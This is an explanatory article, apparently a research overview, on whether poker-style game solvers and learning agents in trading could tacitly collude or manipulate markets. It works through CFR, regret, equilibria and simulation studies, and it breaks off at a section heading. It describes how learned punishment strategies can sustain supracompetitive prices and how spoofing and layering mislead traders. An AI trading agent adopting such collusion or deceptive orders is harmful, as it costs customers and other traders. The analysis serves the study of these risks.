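# Can poker-style game solvers used in trading learn to collude or manipulate markets?

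## Poker solvers, trading agents, and what counts as collusion or manipulation

A game solver is a program that computes an approximate equilibrium strategy for a game, which in poker means a strategy that leaves an opponent little to exploit. Two solvers, DeepStack in late 2016 and Libratus in January 2017, beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces later progress from these solvers to Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, far better than any human.

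People who built the poker program DeepStack founded EquiLibre Technologies, a Prague company whose homepage, *The Next Generation of Algorithmic Trading*, advertises its use of game theory and reinforcement learning. Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the company's agents trade billions of dollars on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq. Agents trained this way might learn to collude tacitly, by keeping profits high alongside rival programs without any agreement, or to manipulate markets, by misleading other traders. No published study has found a poker-derived solver doing either in a live market.

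### Hidden information and equilibrium

Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that players cannot see everything relevant. *DeepStack* (2017) divides a poker position into a private part (each player's two face-down cards) and a public part (the cards on the table and the betting so far). Players cannot distinguish positions that differ only in the opponent's cards, so they must play them the same way. Traders similarly see prices and some standing orders, but not other people's reasons for trading or how much more they intend to buy.

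The usual goal in solving such games is to find an approximate equilibrium, according to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Equilibrium play in poker is partly random and includes bluffs, because a player who bet only with good cards would be easy to read.

Two-player poker is also zero-sum. One player's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to cooperate. In a general-sum game, players can gain or lose together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a small pricing game as an example. Two sellers each pick a whole-number price. A seller's sales equal 10, minus twice its own price, plus the rival's price, and each unit costs 1 to make. The profits for prices of 4 and 5 are below, with the row seller's profit first.

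| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 4 | 18, 18 | 21, 16 |
| Seller charges 5 | 16, 21 | 20, 20 |

In the Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge 4. They would both earn more if both charged 5, but in a single round, a seller whose rival charges 5 does better by dropping to 4 and earning 21. Economists call prices or profits supracompetitive when they are above the level reached when each firm optimises alone in a single round, so 5 is a supracompetitive price.

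### Self-play, regret and Q-learning

Solvers usually get their strategies from self-play, in which copies of a program play each other many times and each adjusts to what the others do. Many self-play methods work by reducing regret. External regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight. Suppose a seller in Rawat's game charges 5 for 100 rounds while its rival charges 5 in half of them and 4 in the other half. The seller earns 1,800. Charging 4 throughout would have earned 1,950, so its external regret is 150, or 1.5 per round. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more the player would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it was played, such as charging 4 whenever it charged 5, and leaving its other actions unchanged. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the main poker-solving algorithm, reduces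 regret separately at every decision point.

Both sums hold the rival's 100 prices fixed. If the rival charged 5 only because the seller had been charging 5, the hindsight figure of 1,950 was never available. This hardly matters against an opponent trying to win every chip, but it matters a good deal when one player's restraint can lead the other to hold back later.

Q-learning, the method in most simulations of collusion, works by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each round it revises one entry:

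Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here *r* is the profit just received, *s′* is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available there. The learning rate α sets how much one round changes the estimate, and the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by acting at random, and the designer usually reduces this exploration to zero over time. The program does not need a model of its rivals. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the environment keeps responding to actions in the same way, but Rawat points out that this assumption fails when several learners adapt to one another.

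### An order book in numbers

Most electronic exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, the visible list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A small one for a single share might look like this:

| Price ($) | Shares wanted | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 100.04 | | 500 |
| 100.03 | | 300 |
| 100.02 | | 200 |
| 100.00 | 200 | |
| 99.99 | 300 | |
| 99.98 | 400 | |

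Someone who wants to buy 300 shares immediately pays $100.02 each for 200 and $100.03 each for the other 100. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is two cents in this book. A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, and profits from the spread. For example, buying 200 shares at $100.00 and selling them at $100.02 earns $4.

A market maker risks losing money to customers who know more than it does. Suppose the best public estimate of a share's value is $100.01. The market maker earns one cent a share from a noise trader, who trades for reasons unrelated to that value. It loses eight cents a share when an informed trader, who has learned that the share is worth $100.10, buys at $100.02. The market maker therefore breaks even if noise traders trade eight shares for every share traded by informed traders, and it must widen the spread if informed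 trading is more common than that. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces this account of the spread to a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom. In Kyle's 1985 model, an informed trader hides among noise traders while a market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders.

A trade is close to zero-sum across everyone in the market, measured against the share's eventual value, but not among the market makers alone. If two market makers both quoted a four-cent spread, both would earn more at their customers' expense. Each would also be tempted to quote three cents and take the other's business, as in the pricing game.

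### Collusion and failed learning

What could hold two sellers at 5? Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the economists' answer: strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from it. Suppose each seller charges 5 as long as both have always done so, and otherwise charges 4 for good. Undercutting then brings 21 once and 18 in every later round, where patience brings 20 each time. Staying at 5 pays if

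20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 21 + 18δ / (1 − δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least one third. Nobody has to talk. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that enforces itself, and adds that the punishment must be credible, meaning that carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest. Memory is indispensable too. When Rawat ran three learning methods on this game without any record of past prices, all three ended at or very near 4.

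High prices alone do not prove collusion under this definition. They can also result from a government price floor, which is one of Harrington's examples, or from bad learning. In Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), simple learning programs settle on high prices without reward or punishment because their estimates become linked. The effect disappears when the designer makes the programs explore carefully or work out what untried actions would have earned. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found both punishment strategies and bad learning among simulated informed traders, who collude by trading less aggressively on what they know. Some programs used a price-trigger strategy, trading with restraint until a price move suggested that another program had not, then competing hard for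 a time. Others rejected aggressive trading too early and never tested it properly again. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Telling them apart is hard. The usual method is a deviation test, which forces one program to undercut the other, then checks whether the other retaliates and whether both return to the high price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) ran this test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, with learning switched off after training, and found the expected retaliation in 1,013. But in 960 pairs, forcing a seller to raise its price set off the same price cut. When paired with a scripted partner that would cooperate until betrayed, 77% of the programs betrayed it within four rounds. A single round of undercutting usually lost money, but the best available plan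 of deviation, which the programs had not discovered, raised profits by 17.5% on average.

Some learned punishments are real, however. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning method and found that learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36% of simulations. The results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that one-round deviations are the easier test, so the share of pairs for which every deviation is unprofitable could be smaller.

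Researchers use the term "algorithmic collusion" loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies it to any supracompetitive outcome, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) identifies at least three different phenomena that go by the name. Harrington's narrower sense is more useful for poker-derived systems. If prices are high only because the alternatives are untried, they are unlikely to last against a program that evaluates alternatives well, as CFR does at every decision point. But they would survive a better optimiser if real punishment made undercutting a mistake.

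### Spoofing and other manipulation

Spoofing is misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose a trader who wants to buy 200 shares from the book above first offers to sell 5,000 shares at $100.03 and higher. Other sellers see what looks like heavy supply and cut their price to $100.00, while other buyers hold off on buying. The trader buys 200 shares at $100.00, saving $4, and cancels the sell orders. Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* calls this stacking of orders at several prices "layering", a specific form of spoofing.

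The US Dodd-Frank Act, as quoted in guidance from the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...". The definition depends on intent because cancelling is ordinary, and market makers withdraw quotes all day as prices move. Manipulation is the broader practice of trading or posting orders to push a price, or other people's beliefs about it, away from where genuine supply and demand would put it. Another example is buying heavily in the last minutes of the day to raise a closing price that determines the payout on another contract. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) used order records that identify individual traders and found that spoofing makes prices more volatile and trading more expensive.

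A spoof order resembles a bluff, since both work by making someone misread hidden information. Poker allows bluffing and poker solvers do it routinely, so nothing in the method itself would steer a trading version away from false orders if they were profitable. A trader can also spoof alone, as long as others react to the order book, whereas collusion requires at least two parties to hold back from competing.

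### Frozen, learning and copied solvers

Much depends on whether a firm freezes the solver after training it offline. DeepStack counts as frozen even though it computed its moves during play, because the same situation always produced the same probabilities. A frozen solver cannot develop a new understanding with the rivals it meets, so any restraint it shows must come from training. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers with strangers from other training runs, their prices fell from about 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Freezing does not rule out collusion, however. The same researchers wrote working punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, so a frozen program can carry such a rule if something in training puts it there. Freezing also does little to prevent spoofing, because a solver could learn it in a simulated market where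 others react to displayed orders and keep using it after being frozen.

A solver that keeps learning while it trades can adapt to the particular programs around it. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, cite earlier simulations in which re-matched sellers began to collude again after roughly 40,000 rounds. That would take about 110 years for a shop that reprices daily, but only about eleven hours for a program that acts once a second. However, a real market is noisier and more crowded than a two-seller simulation, and mistakes made while learning cost money. Luo and colleagues found less collusion in their own experiments with Q-learning sellers when the interaction was shorter, and much less when the two sellers had different costs.

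If one firm runs several copies of a solver for a single profit account, the copies have no reason to compete with each other, and the firm is in effect one large trader. If several firms buy the same solver from one vendor, each copy may face the same opponent it trained against in self-play, which removes the protection that unfamiliar opponents provided in the frozen-seller experiment. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that algorithmic collusion arises only when designers tune the programs jointly, which would make it explicit collusion by the designers. Luo and colleagues give some reason to doubt that joint tuning is necessary. With equal costs, every type of algorithm they tested had at least one equilibrium in which separate, self-interested choices of program led to a collusive outcome.

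### The available evidence

No one has directly observed a solver colluding or manipulating a market, so the evidence is indirect. Mathematical results establish what regret-minimising methods guarantee, and in which games. Researchers also run learning programs in simulated shops and exchanges, where they can freeze the programs, change their opponents and provoke responses. Court and enforcement records document people and firms that spoofed or fixed prices, often with software simpler than a solver. Studies of live markets cover other kinds of algorithm. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites work linking pricing software to higher margins at German petrol stations and higher rents in the United States. That paper is part of a newer line of research that tries to detect collusion from the structure of the programs' strategies.

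Most of the detail comes from simulations, and nearly all of them study Q-learning or related algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common even in commercial pricing. Q-learning is even further from the methods that won at poker.

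## Theory: what a poker solver guarantees and where the guarantee ends

Q-learning estimates each action's value, while CFR keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the strategy the player was using. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR and proved a guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. That proof underlies most later poker programs, but it depends on conditions that markets rarely meet.

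### How CFR finds a strategy

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain the basic rule, called regret matching, with a game of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. A player who shows rock against paper loses $1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won $1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching chooses each action next time with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, which gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then shows scissors and loses to rock:

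| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round 1 (rock against paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy for round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 (scissors against rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategy for round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In poker, a player makes several decisions in a hand without seeing the opponent's cards. CFR therefore applies regret matching at each information set, a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker, a toy game that researchers use for testing, has only twelve information sets. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. If the second player holds the queen and the first player bets, the first player could have the jack or the king, and those two positions form one information set for the second player.

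For each action *a* at an information set *I*, CFR computes a counterfactual value:

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) u(h, a), summed over the positions h in I

Here π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to position *h*. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the program keeps learning about positions it currently avoids. The other factor, u(h, a), is the player's expected payoff from taking action *a* there if play then follows the current strategies.

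Suppose the first player currently bets every king and half of all jacks. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, so the weights are 1/6 for the king and 1/12 for the jack. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, which gives a counterfactual value of −2/6 + 2/12 = −1/6. Folding loses one chip either way, for a value of −1/4, so calling is better.

The instantaneous regret compares each action with the player's current mixture σ:

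rᵗ(I, a) = vᵗ(I, a) − Σ σᵗ(I, b) vᵗ(I, b), summed over all actions b

If the second player currently calls half the time, the mixture is worth −5/24, so calling has a regret of +1/24 and folding −1/24. CFR adds these to the totals from earlier rounds of self-play and then applies regret matching:

Rᵀ(I, a) = r¹(I, a) + r²(I, a) + … + rᵀ(I, a)

σᵀ⁺¹(I, a) = R₊ᵀ(I, a) / Σ R₊ᵀ(I, b)

The plus sign means that negative totals count as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses at random. In this example calling becomes more likely, which makes bluffing with the jack less profitable for the first player. If the first player had bet with a jack only a third of the time, calling and folding would have been worth the same, and neither action would have gained any regret.

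The strategies from single rounds swing about, and an opponent who knew the rule could exploit them. What converges is the average, in which each round counts in proportion to πᵢᵗ(I), the probability that the player's own choices would lead to *I*:

σ̄ᵀ(I, a) = Σ πᵢᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σ πᵢᵗ(I), summed over rounds t

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so CFR can reduce regret at each set independently. The average regret is at most Δ|I|√|A|/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| the number of the player's information sets, |A| the largest number of actions at any of them and T the number of rounds. Halving this limit takes four times as many rounds.

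In practice the method often converges faster than that. When Rawat ran CFR on Kuhn poker, the two players' combined exploitability (the amount perfectly prepared opponents could win from them) fell below 0.01 chips after 930 rounds. A variant called CFR+, which resets negative regret totals to zero after every round, needed 340 rounds. Researchers have used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, a game with more than 10¹⁷ states.

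### Why the result is safe with two opposed players

If each player in a two-player zero-sum game has an average external regret of at most ε after T rounds, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. This means that neither player could gain more than 2ε by changing only their own strategy.

To prove this, let v be the first player's average winnings per round. Because the first player has low regret, no fixed strategy would have won more than v + ε against the second player's average strategy. The second player also has low regret and wins exactly what the first player loses, so no fixed strategy of the second player could have held the first player's average strategy below v − ε. The first player's average strategy therefore wins at least v − ε against the second player's average strategy, and switching to another strategy would gain at most 2ε. The same reasoning works for the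 second player.

The strategy is safe because the proof's floor of v − ε holds against every opponent, including one who has studied the strategy to beat it. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that a player using an exact equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, provided that the players take turns in any seat that carries an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors such a player cannot win on average either, but in poker, opponents make mistakes, and the equilibrium player profits from them without having to predict them. Two players can compute their equilibrium strategies separately, because in this class of games any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

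Ordinary Q-learning offers no such protection. Rawat describes a simulated soccer game in which researchers trained a separate challenger to beat each program. The Q-learning program, whose moves were fully predictable, won none of its games against its challenger. A version that planned for the worst case and randomised its moves won 37.5%.

No-limit hold'em is far too large for CFR to visit every position. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill et al., 2015) puts the size of a full strategy for one version at 8.2 × 10¹⁶⁰ entries. The programs that beat professionals added search, which means working out a more detailed strategy for the current situation during play. Libratus did this once a hand was close enough to its end to solve the rest completely. DeepStack looked only a few moves ahead and used a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond.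 In poker, that value depends on what each player believes about the other's cards, so the network took those beliefs as an input. Student of Games later used search and learned values to play four games in which two sides have opposed interests: chess, Go, two-player hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden fugitive.

Search can keep the guarantee in such games. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes the theorem behind this: if the program searches properly, an opponent can never gain more by exploiting the refined strategy than by exploiting the original one.

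### What is lost when players can gain together

The proof used the second player's regret to set a lower bound on the first player's winnings. That step fails if the payoffs are not exactly opposed. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) explain in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that when external regret is low in a general-sum game, play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action.

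Neller and Lanctot give an example of a game in which coordination matters. Two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a football match:

| | Second chooses film | Second chooses football |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses film | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose they alternate, with a film one week and football the next. Each earns 1.5 on average. Always choosing their own favourite would have earned each of them only 1, so neither has any regret. Each person's average strategy is to choose the film half the time. If both followed that strategy independently, they would choose different events half the time and earn 0.75 each on average. Either could then do better by always choosing their favourite, so the average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, even though neither person had any regret when they alternated. A solver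 that outputs average strategies could fail to produce an equilibrium in a general-sum game for the same reason.

The game also has three Nash equilibria: both choose the film, both choose football, or both randomise with particular probabilities. If each person separately computes the equilibria and picks their favourite, they go to different places and earn nothing. Brown and Sandholm give a similar example with more players, the Lemonade Stand Game, in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, wherever on the ring it starts, but players who each choose their own version will probably not end up evenly spaced. A player can therefore lose while using an exact Nash equilibrium strategy, as Facebook AI pointed out when presenting Pluribus, a six-player poker program.

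Finding a Nash equilibrium is also harder. Soleymani and Piliouras note that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players when payoffs are general-sum, which computer scientists regard as strong evidence that no efficient method can solve all such games. Their algorithm keeps each player's total regret below 96√n(2 + log d), where n is the number of players and d the number of actions, however long play lasts. The distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, compared with 1/√T for older methods. This result applies when all players use the algorithm and each observes exactly what every action would have earned on average, information that traders do not have. Faster learning also does not determine which coarse correlated equilibrium the players reach, and some of those in pricing games have high prices.

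The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not extend to trading just because trading is roughly zero-sum across the whole market. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the others' combined gain or loss. Brown and Sandholm use this to show that three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games. In the earlier pricing game, counting the customers as the dummy player makes the total zero, but the two sellers still share an interest in a higher price.

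In every finite game, CFR's average performance still catches up with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and CFR eventually stops using strictly dominated actions, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. If the two sellers met once and could charge only 4 or 5, charging 4 would always earn more, so CFR would settle on 4. If they meet repeatedly, this protection can disappear, because charging a high price today may lead the other seller to charge more tomorrow.

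### Pluribus and multiplayer poker

The safety theorem covers only two-player games, so it does not apply to six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for the six-player game anyway. Their goal was to beat strong humans consistently rather than to reach any particular kind of equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes the program's success to a combination of known techniques, including self-play with a form of CFR and depth-limited search.

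Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, which took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During play, it searched for a better strategy for the current situation. Because opponents might change their behaviour later in the hand, the search let every player choose among four ways of continuing: the rough strategy, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. A strategy that did well against only one of these would score badly.

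In one experiment, a single copy played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high win rate against such players. In the other experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

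Methods without a guarantee can therefore work very well outside two-player games. It is less clear how much the six-player hands Pluribus played differed from two-player ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) points out that most players fold in the first round of betting, so many six-player hands become two-player contests. The remaining players then compete for a fixed pot, which is the kind of game solvers handle best. Market makers do not usually drop out and leave two rivals competing for a fixed sum.

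Collusion is an obvious concern in the experiment where five copies of Pluribus played against one human. Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not know who its opponents were, so Brown and Sandholm conclude that the copies "could not intentionally collude" against the human. That seems right about intention, but copies that learned by playing each other could still have habits that happen to work together against an outsider. The match with one copy among five humans is better evidence that the program was strong on its own.

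Li and Huang measured how often search makes a strategy worse in small three-player poker games. They used the best-response gap, which is the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. They counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 of the ante, the chip that each player puts in at the start. When the search weighted positions the way Pluribus does, 20% of updates were harmful in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game. Switching to the best reply to the opponents' current strategies was harmful in 80% of updates in Kuhn and 12% in Leduc.

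In one of their examples, a player switches to an action that leaves its own payoff the same but moves one chip from one opponent to the other. The opponent who loses the chip now has a reason to change strategy, so the original strategies are no longer in equilibrium. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because a change that leaves one player's payoff the same also leaves the other's the same. With three players, one can help or hurt a particular rival without affecting its own payoff, and a solver that maximizes only its own payoff has no reason to prefer either.

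Li and Huang also derive an upper limit on how much an update can raise the gap. A program can compute the limit after each search and keep its old strategy if the limit is too high. In the tests, this check stopped every harmful update. It accepted 86% of the updates from a standard search method in Leduc poker, but only 41% in Kuhn poker. The limit has an extra term if the players' total payoff can vary, as it does when a casino takes a share of each pot. A group of market makers would also need the extra term, because their total profit depends on how much their customers pay. Li and Huang's proof assumes a search that runs to the end of the game, and they call extending it to shorter searches the main open problem.

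Even a perfect measurement of the best-response gap would not detect collusion. The gap is what one player could gain by deviating alone, and that gain is zero if colluding traders punish every deviation severely enough.

### Solving for a team

Poker's rules forbid collusion, and poker sites search their records for it. Without the rule, two partners could share information about their cards, or keep raising each other until a third player folded.

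Researchers have nonetheless computed how such partners should play. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) cites some of this work, including *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*. "Ex ante" means that the partners agree on a plan before the cards are dealt and cannot communicate during the hand. The plan can include shared randomness. For example, the partners can randomly pick one of several strategies for both to use, without the opponent knowing which.

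When two players in a three-player game share one payoff, the game becomes a contest between two sides. Li and Huang therefore list zero-sum team games among the settings where researchers can again prove guarantees. Computing a solution is still hard because the partners see different cards and cannot tell each other about them. But game solving can evidently produce deliberate collusion if a designer gives several players a common payoff.

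In Pluribus's self-play, each seat played for its own chips. A trading solver trained the same way would have no built-in reason to protect its rivals' profits. Any collusion would have to come from what the solver itself could gain by competing less aggressively, which depends on the game it is playing.

### Why a market is a different game

The most important difference between two-player poker and market making is where the money comes from. Two poker players can only win money from each other, so they can't both profit. Market makers compete for the money noise traders pay them, but they would all earn more from a wider spread.

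A designer could apply the two-player theorem to a market by treating all other traders as a single opponent whose only aim is to make the solver lose. The guarantee would then hold but be of little use, because a trader can avoid losing to such an opponent by not trading. Poker prevents this with forced bets. In two-player limit hold'em, a player who always folds loses 0.75 small bets per hand, according to Zinkevich and colleagues. A trading strategy that is safe against an entirely hostile market would probably trade very little. To earn more, the solver needs assumptions about how other traders behave, and its results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

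Markets also have no complete rulebook, whereas a poker solver is given the deck, the legal bets and the payoff at the end of every hand. Brown and Sandholm explain that CFR can calculate what an untried action would have earned because it has access to every player's strategy during self-play. A trading firm cannot rerun the market with a different order to see how its rivals would have reacted. It has to build a simulator, and any guarantee from CFR applies to the simulator.

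Simplified models caused problems even in poker. Zinkevich and colleagues shrank two-player limit hold'em to about 1.65 trillion states by grouping similar hands. After two billion rounds, their strategy could lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand in the shrunken game, but they warned that an opponent in the real game might still exploit it by using distinctions the model had removed. Waugh and colleagues point out that parts of a game that good players never reach can still matter, because the threat of going there may deter bad play. Leaving those parts out removes that deterrent from the model. Similarly, a market simulator could hide the possibility of collusion if it omits aggressive responses to undercutting, or exaggerate it if it makes rivals react too predictably.

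Poker solvers also treat each hand as a separate game, so they have no reason to give up chips now in the hope of gentler treatment later. In trading, the same firms trade the same shares with each other all day, and each can observe at least part of what the others did before. If a designer trains a solver on short, separate trading episodes, it cannot learn to reward or punish rivals for what they did in earlier episodes. If the simulated market continues and rivals respond to past behaviour, such strategies become possible, and the two-player theorem gives no reason to expect a solver to avoid them.

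*The Applicability of Self-Play Algorithms to Trading and Forecasting Financial Markets* (Posth, Kotlarz and colleagues, 2021) is a conceptual study of whether self-play could work in markets as well as games. It describes "enormous potential" but lists several obstacles. The information that matters to a trader has no clear boundary and is partly unknown. Prices can change within microseconds, while many economic statistics appear weekly, monthly or quarterly. The data are noisy, and the processes behind them change over time, so a system trained on old data may learn patterns that no longer hold. There may also be too little data. Developers can generate more by simulating prices as a random process, training a model to imitate market data or having many artificial traders trade with one another, but they then have to show that the result behaves like a real market.

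Posth and colleagues' other main concern was the number of players. Self-play usually involves two players, whereas a trader faces either the market as a whole or a huge number of participants. They argue that this hardly matters for one small trader, because if its orders do not noticeably move prices, it can train on historical data or any realistic simulation. They expect a sharp change once an agent grows large enough to move the market, because its training then has to include other traders' responses. The prospects for tacit collusion change at about the same point, because a trader too small to affect prices cannot keep them high by holding back or punish a rival who refuses to do the same.

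## Theory: which learning rules can settle on collusive prices

Suppose two market makers are each large enough to affect the spread. In every round, each quotes either a wide spread or a narrow one, and they earn the following amounts, with the row trader's profit first:

| | Rival quotes wide | Rival quotes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes wide | 1, 1 | 0, 1.8 |
| Quotes narrow | 1.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

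In a single round, quoting a narrow spread earns more whatever the rival does, so both quote narrow spreads and earn 0.2. Whether two learning programs settle on narrow spreads depends on their learning rule and on whether their designers had them solve one round or the whole series.

### When punishment can keep a spread wide

Rawat's two sellers could hold a price of 5 by threatening to charge 4 for good, a strategy called grim trigger. The market makers can threaten narrow quotes in the same way, and quoting wide is then at least as profitable as undercutting if

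1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1.8 + 0.2δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ 1.8 − 1.6δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5. Traders who meet many times a second easily satisfy this condition because they hardly discount the next round. Slow detection is a bigger obstacle. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice the undercutting, the undercutter earns 1.8 in each of those rounds and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. For a delay of ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.933.

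Collusion can fail if both traders know which round is last. Nobody can punish a trader after the last round, so both quote narrow spreads in it. Their quotes in the second-to-last round then have no effect on the last, so they quote narrow spreads there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

But this unravelling requires exact optimisation. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, point out that threats of this kind form an approximate equilibrium of a pricing game with T rounds, with an error of about 1/T per round. In the market makers' game, the best departure from grim trigger is to undercut only in the last round, which gains 0.8 in total, or 0.0008 per round over 1,000 rounds. Game solvers stop at approximate equilibria, so a solver with a tolerance above 0.0008 per round could accept wide quotes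 in nearly every round.

### High prices with no external regret

Low external regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which requires

E[u(a, b)] ≥ E[u(a′, b)] for every fixed action a′,

where *a* is the player's own action, *b* is the rival's, and the average is over their joint play. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved that such an equilibrium can have prices as high as one likes. In their example, two sellers have no costs, and a seller charging *p* against a rival charging *q* earns p / (1 + eᵖ⁻ᑫ). The dearer seller loses some customers but not all of them. The competitive price is 2, at which each seller earns 1. Customers always buy from one seller or the other, so there is no limit to what the two could charge together.

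In the collusive pattern, both sellers charge a low price L in some rounds and a much higher price H in the others, always switching together. The share of rounds at L is H / (L + H), and the pattern is an equilibrium if

H² e^(−H/L) ≤ L² e^(−L).

If L = 4 and H = 36, the left side is about 0.16 and the right side about 0.29, so the condition holds. Both sellers charge 4 in 90% of rounds and 36 in the rest. They split the customers equally, so each earns 2 in the low-price rounds and 18 in the others, an average of 3.6. A seller that always charged about 3.4 would average 2.3, because it would sell at too low a price in the rounds when its rival charges 36. A seller that always charged about 32.5 would average 3.15, because it would sell almost nothing in the rounds when its rival charges 4. No fixed price earns more than 3.6, so neither seller has any external regret, although even their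 lower price is twice the competitive price.

The pattern shows up clearly in swap regret. In the rounds where the seller charged 4, charging 3.2 instead would have raised its profit from 2 to 2.2. In the rounds where it charged 36, charging 32.5 would have raised its profit from 18 to 31.5. Together, the two changes would have added about 1.5 to its average profit per round.

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. With equal costs, two external-regret minimisers can each earn at least 3.4% of a monopolist's profit whenever demand does not increase with price. In numerical examples, the best equilibrium gave each about 37%. Two swap-regret minimisers earn almost nothing because prices end up within about one price step of cost. A pair with one of each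 can still sustain high prices, but with three or more firms, two swap-regret minimisers are enough to bring prices down.

These results show that collusive outcomes exist, but Maiti and colleagues caution that an arbitrary external-regret minimiser need not reach one. In the example above, both sellers have to jump between 4 and 36 in the same rounds. A designer could arrange this by scripting the sequence in both programs and having each fall back on an ordinary learning rule if the other deviates. Separately designed programs have no obvious way to find the same sequence.

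### Learners that give up losing prices

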